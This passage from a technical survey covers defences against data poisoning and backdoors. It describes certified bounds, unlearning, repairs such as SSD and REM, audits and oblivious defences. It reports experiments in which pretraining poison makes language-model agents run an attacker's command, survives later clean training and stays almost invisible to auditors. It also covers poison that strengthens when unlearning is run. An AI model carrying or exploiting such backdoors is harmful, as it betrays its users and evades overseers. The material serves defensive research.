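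The experiments used linear models with at most 10 features, 80 to 320 training samples and a time limit of one hour per problem. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver found the exact worst case only when the attacker flipped five or fewer labels. Methods like Abstract Gradient Training certified nothing on these datasets because they need more data. The exact result depends on a fixed random seed and sample order.

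### The fewest flips that could change a prediction

A learner may want an answer that doesn't depend on one training procedure. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that it is also NP-hard to find the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives a chosen input the attacker's label.

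They therefore computed bounds on the number. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solved the problem exactly for each part and added up the answers. For the upper bound, they added many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label, trained a classifier and counted how many of the original samples it got wrong.

In one set of 1,404 handwritten digits, flipping two labels made a linear classifier classify a certain 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound on the flips needed to change a prediction ranged from under 1% to 32% of the training labels. The lower bounds were much weaker. On the largest dataset, with 80,136 census records, the average lower bound was 87 flips and the average upper bound was 2,542, and for most inputs the lower bound was zero. Computing each bound took a few minutes or less per input.

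These numbers don't show what a particular learner would do. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels used to obtain the upper bound and retrained, the new classifier made the attacker's intended prediction for only 17% of inputs on the digits, but for almost all inputs on several text datasets. The lower bound also doesn't certify an ordinary learner's predictions, because such a learner accepts some training errors and may change its prediction before any classifier can fit all the poisoned labels.

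### Comparing the methods

| Method | Changes covered | Budget | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, CIFAR-10 | any added or removed samples | 9 of 50,000 | 50 small networks | about 75 minutes of training |
| Voting, tool choice | any added or removed fine-tuning examples | about 249 of 50,000 | 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model | 150 seconds per answer |
| Smoothing, CIFAR-10 | flipped labels | 175 of 50,000 | linear, on fixed features | little more than ordinary classification |
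| Counting flips per model, CIFAR-10 | flipped labels | 219 of 50,000 | 10 infinitely wide networks, on fixed features | grows polynomially with the data |
| Abstract Gradient Training, retinal scans | flipped labels (other versions cover any replacement) | about 600 per batch of 6,000 | last layer of a small network | typically less than double the training time |
| Mixed-integer programming | flipped labels (other versions cover any replacement) | 5 of 100 | linear, 9 features | up to an hour |

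The budgets are not directly comparable. In the first three rows, they apply to half of the test inputs, and in the fourth, to half of those classified correctly. The budget for retinal scans is the point at which the certified benefit of fine-tuning disappears, and the budget in the last row is the largest for which the solver found the exact worst case.

### The distance from current language models

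The largest language models with per-prediction certificates appear to be those of Ghitu and Wicker, which have between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Leading commercial models are almost certainly much larger. A more serious limitation is that the certificates cover only the data used in fine-tuning. All 500 voting models start from the same pretrained model, so if an attacker has already put a backdoor in it, they could all give the attacker's answer.

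Extending the vote to pretraining would severely limit the data available to each model. To certify an answer against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, a learner would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Their 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would leave 520 million for each, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The learner could train larger models by repeating the data, but each would still see only 1/500 of the text.

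## Repairing a model after training

A learner may discover an attack only once the model is in use, perhaps because a supplier turns out to be malicious or because someone comes across the trigger. By then it is too late to filter the data or choose a safer training method, so the learner has to repair or replace the model.

### Retraining

If the learner knows every sample that the attacker added, it can delete them and retrain, which by definition produces a clean model. If the attacker replaced clean samples, the learner also has to recover the originals.

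The main drawback of retraining is the amount of computation it takes. In the experiment on AI agents by Hu and colleagues, pretraining the model with 4 billion parameters took 4.5 days on 16 graphics processors, or about 1,700 processor-hours. The three later training stages together took about 100. Redoing a poisoned fine-tuning stage is therefore fairly quick, but removing poison from the pretraining data means repeating pretraining and every stage after it.

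A learner that uses the partition vote from the last section can sometimes avoid retraining every model. With 50 models, deleting one poisoned sample means retraining only the model trained on it. But 500 poisoned samples spread at random would reach practically every part of the data, so practically every model would need retraining.

Repair is harder when the learner hasn't found all the poison, and it seldom does. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put a small white patch on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same label. Deleting the known poisoned images and retraining did nothing to remove the backdoor when the learner had found fewer than 80% of them. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain in the data, enough to install the backdoor again.

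In a second test, half the cats and half the dogs had their labels swapped. Retraining helped steadily more as the learner found more of the wrong labels. This difference from the first test fits the earlier rule of thumb about the number and share of poisoned samples.

### Unlearning when the learner knows all the poison

Machine unlearning methods are meant to reproduce the effect of retraining with a fraction of the computation. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of them under conditions that favour the learner. Each method had the full list of poisoned samples and could use up to 10% of the original training computation.

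The simplest method continues ordinary training on the clean samples. Some methods change only the last few layers, and others update the model to increase its loss on the poisoned samples. SCRUB uses distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A copy of the poisoned model learns to match the original on clean samples and to differ from it on poisoned ones.

The first attack was an availability attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with no limit on how much the attacker could change each poisoned image. The table shows test accuracy after the repair.

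| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Further training on clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Training run backwards | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

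The paper's title is too pessimistic for this attack. With 1,250 poisoned images, further training on clean data recovered 17 of the 20 points of accuracy lost to the attack. SCRUB recovered about three quarters of the loss by the paper's own figures, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it completely fails against availability attacks. The other three methods in the table left the model worse than before, and running training backwards reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing.

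Targeted attacks were much harder to undo. The researchers used gradient matching to make the network mislabel chosen photographs, and studied the roughly 30% of targets on which the attack worked. Further clean training kept the model accurate but typically failed to correct those photographs. Running training backwards corrected some of them but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. No method removed a backdoor from GPT-2, a small language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews.

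Their last test looks for harmless traces of the deleted data. They added random noise ξ to 750 training images, which barely affects accuracy but leaves the trained model slightly dependent on that noise. For each image they computed

⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s‖g‖)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image and s is the standard deviation of the noise. For a model that never saw the noise, this quantity averages zero. In one experiment the average was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and 0.23 afterwards, so about two thirds of the trace remained. A learner who cares only about the model's behaviour could live with this. But a common test of unlearning, which uses a sample's loss to guess whether the model trained on it, had suggested that most of the methods worked well.

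Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and tested them on linear models. Poison moves the parameters further than the same number of random clean samples would. It also moves them in directions that clean data hardly affect, so further clean training does not bring them back.

Suppose poison has moved one parameter away from its clean value, and the clean loss has curvature h around that value. Each step of size η in further training on clean data multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, about 0.003% of the distance is left after 100 steps. With h = 0.01, about 90% is left, and with h = 0 nothing changes. An availability attack has to raise the clean loss, so further training can undo some of the damage. A targeted attack or backdoor can change the model in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat, and further training then removes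 little of the change.

*MUBox* (2025) likewise found that the success of unlearning varied a lot with the type and setting of the attack, even when the learner had identified the poisoned data.

### Backdoors that survive later training

After pretraining, developers train a language model further, usually on carefully chosen data. If this training also removed backdoors, they would not need a separate repair step.

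Hu and colleagues tested this with three clean stages: training on example answers, on human preferences between answers, and on tasks with checkable results. The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data and was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. The table shows how often the most effective combination of trigger and poison design worked on the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

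| Stage just completed | At least one of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| Example answers | 92.0% | 48.7% |
| Preferences | 91.3% | 48.3% |
| Checkable tasks | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The first clean stage made the backdoor more effective. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, and that it learned this format from the example answers.

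Other versions of the attack succeeded far less often. With a rare trigger, the final success rate was 10.5% with 32 attempts and 1.8% with one. Writing the poisoned documents differently lowered the 32-attempt rate to 3.2% with the better trigger and to zero with the rare one. Neither an attacker nor a developer can therefore be sure whether a pretraining backdoor will survive later training.

The poisoning did not show up on five standard benchmarks after pretraining, where the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% across all triggers and designs and the clean model scored 58.3%.

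In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, a language-switching backdoor gradually weakened as the model trained on more clean pretraining text. Several differences could explain this, though neither experiment separates them. Hu and colleagues used far more poison, roughly 500,000 documents, and their clean stages were short, using about 6% as much computation as pretraining. Those stages also taught new skills instead of continuing the original task.

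### Repairs that need only some of the poison

A learner who carefully checks a random tenth of the training data should find about a tenth of the poison. Goel and colleagues found one method that could repair a model with only that much of the poison identified, called Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD). SSD measures how strongly each parameter affects the loss on the known poisoned samples relative to the rest of the data, then shrinks the parameters for which this ratio is unusually high. Pruning is a cruder version that sets the suspicious parameters to zero.

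With 10% of the poison identified, SSD removed the white-patch backdoor but lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It had no effect on the attack that swapped cat and dog labels. For the patch, a few parameters had ratios as high as 800, while for the swapped labels no ratio reached 200, so SSD had no small group of parameters to shrink. SSD also failed in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, even with all the poison identified. They attribute this to their attacks being more adversarial than a simple patch.

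Schoepf and Foster (2024) report in *Potion* that a later version of SSD does less damage, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, try to handle both triggers and wrong labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Add spare units to the network.
2. Train the original part to stop giving the known poisoned samples their false labels. This also damages its accuracy.
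3. Restore accuracy by training on all the data, including any poison nobody has found. The known poisoned samples all pass through the same spare units, and every other sample passes through its own random selection of them.
4. Delete the spare units.

The shared units are meant to absorb what the poisoned samples have in common, so that the original part does not learn it again. The tests used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted samples and covered random wrong labels, swapped classes and a trigger. The table shows averages over these three problems, with 10% to 100% of the corrupted samples identified.

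| Method | Corrupted samples classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known samples | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Training run backwards | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion works well on triggers, but its averages are low because it ruins the model when the corrupted samples have little in common. REM is the only method here that both corrected most of the damage and kept the model accurate. It has not yet been shown to work against clean-label attacks like gradient matching, or against attackers who know about it. An attacker can also exploit the repair. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes poison that becomes more effective when the learner runs an unlearning method, in some cases more than doubling its success rate.

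Some repairs stop a model from giving the attacker's label but don't restore the correct one. One distillation method that Goel and colleagues tested trains the model to answer at random on the known poisoned samples. An image with the trigger may then no longer get the attacker's label, but the model still doesn't recognise what the image shows.

Another option is to distill the model into a completely new one. If the new model learns only from the old one's answers to clean inputs, it may never learn what a rare trigger does. However, a general preference could still pass to the new model through harmless-looking answers, as in the Phantom Transfer attack.

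*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) defines a repair as complete only if the backdoor is entirely gone and the model does about as well as the clean one on its normal task. A model that meets this standard can still make different mistakes from the clean one, and a learner who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is entirely gone.

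### Auditing the finished model

An audit examines the finished model for signs of an attack. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that defences at this stage typically use the model's internals and a small clean dataset. These defences are designed to detect a poisoned model, recognise inputs that contain a trigger, or force the model to behave normally.

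Draganov and colleagues used three methods to audit language models that had acquired a hidden preference through Phantom Transfer. In the first, one language model questions the audited model at length and another judges the conversation. In the second, the auditor writes the opening of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and the audited model finishes it. This method requires a model with public parameters. In the third, the auditor asks the model about its favourite things.

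The audits sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place. They did better when a model's preference affected its ordinary answers than when it appeared only in response to a trigger, because an auditor who does not know the trigger mostly sees normal behaviour.

A poisoned model can show an auditor almost no sign of the attack. The poisoned agents trained by Hu and colleagues produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of answers on a standard set of command-line tasks, and in at most 0.06% on trigger-free versions of the prompts used to test the attack. Even at 0.06%, an auditor would need about 5,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

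Audits also don't repair the model, so a developer who finds a strange preference still has to trace it to particular data or try one of the repairs above. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, for example by restricting its permissions or asking a person to approve risky commands. These checks leave the backdoor in place but can prevent harm.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

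*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents repairs that work the same way whether or not the model has a backdoor. The paper compares them to washing your hands without first checking for germs. Such repairs could remove even the undetectable backdoors that a malicious trainer can plant.

Suppose the true rule is y = 3x + 2, and an attacker has made a model output 100 at x = 5 while leaving it correct almost everywhere else. To recover the value at 5, the learner runs the model on two random inputs, say 1 and 3, and gets 5 and 11. The straight line through these two points gives the correct value, 17, at x = 5. The learner repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median, so a few wrong outputs don't change the result.

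When inputs have many features, the learner picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, so that each point, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. The attacker can't corrupt the model's answers on many ordinary inputs without making the model visibly inaccurate. Averaging the model's answers close to the input of interest would be less safe, because an attacker could corrupt all the answers in that neighbourhood.

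This method needs no new labelled data, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of features. But with many features, the two points tend to lie close together and far from the input, so small errors in the model's answers grow as the line extends to the input. To guarantee a final error of at most 1 with 100 features, the theorem requires the model to be within 1/2,000 of the true labels on most inputs. A second version reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels is not malicious. A third handles polynomials, but its errors grow much faster with the number of features.

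Goldwasser and colleagues can also repair a whole model when the true labels come close to a sum of a few strong patterns in yes-or-no features. Shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few features have this form. An accurate model must contain those patterns too, whatever else the attacker has put in it. The learner extracts them from the suspect model and estimates their weights from clean samples, which leaves the attacker almost no influence on the result.

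The target differs slightly from the clean model defined earlier. The defender chooses it in advance, without reference to the suspect model. It could be the true linear rule or the output of an honest training run. The repaired model has to be accurate and practically the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. This is a much stronger guarantee than that a known symptom has disappeared.

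One way to repair a suspect model is to work out the right answer to each input from the model's answers to random other inputs. The model must be accurate on average, which the learner can check with a modest number of clean samples. The true labels must also have a suitable structure, which the learner usually has to take on trust. The proofs further assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known set. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every distribution, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could help real systems. Using it on a language model would require a rule for inferring the right answer to one prompt from the answers to random others, and no such rule is known for ordinary text.
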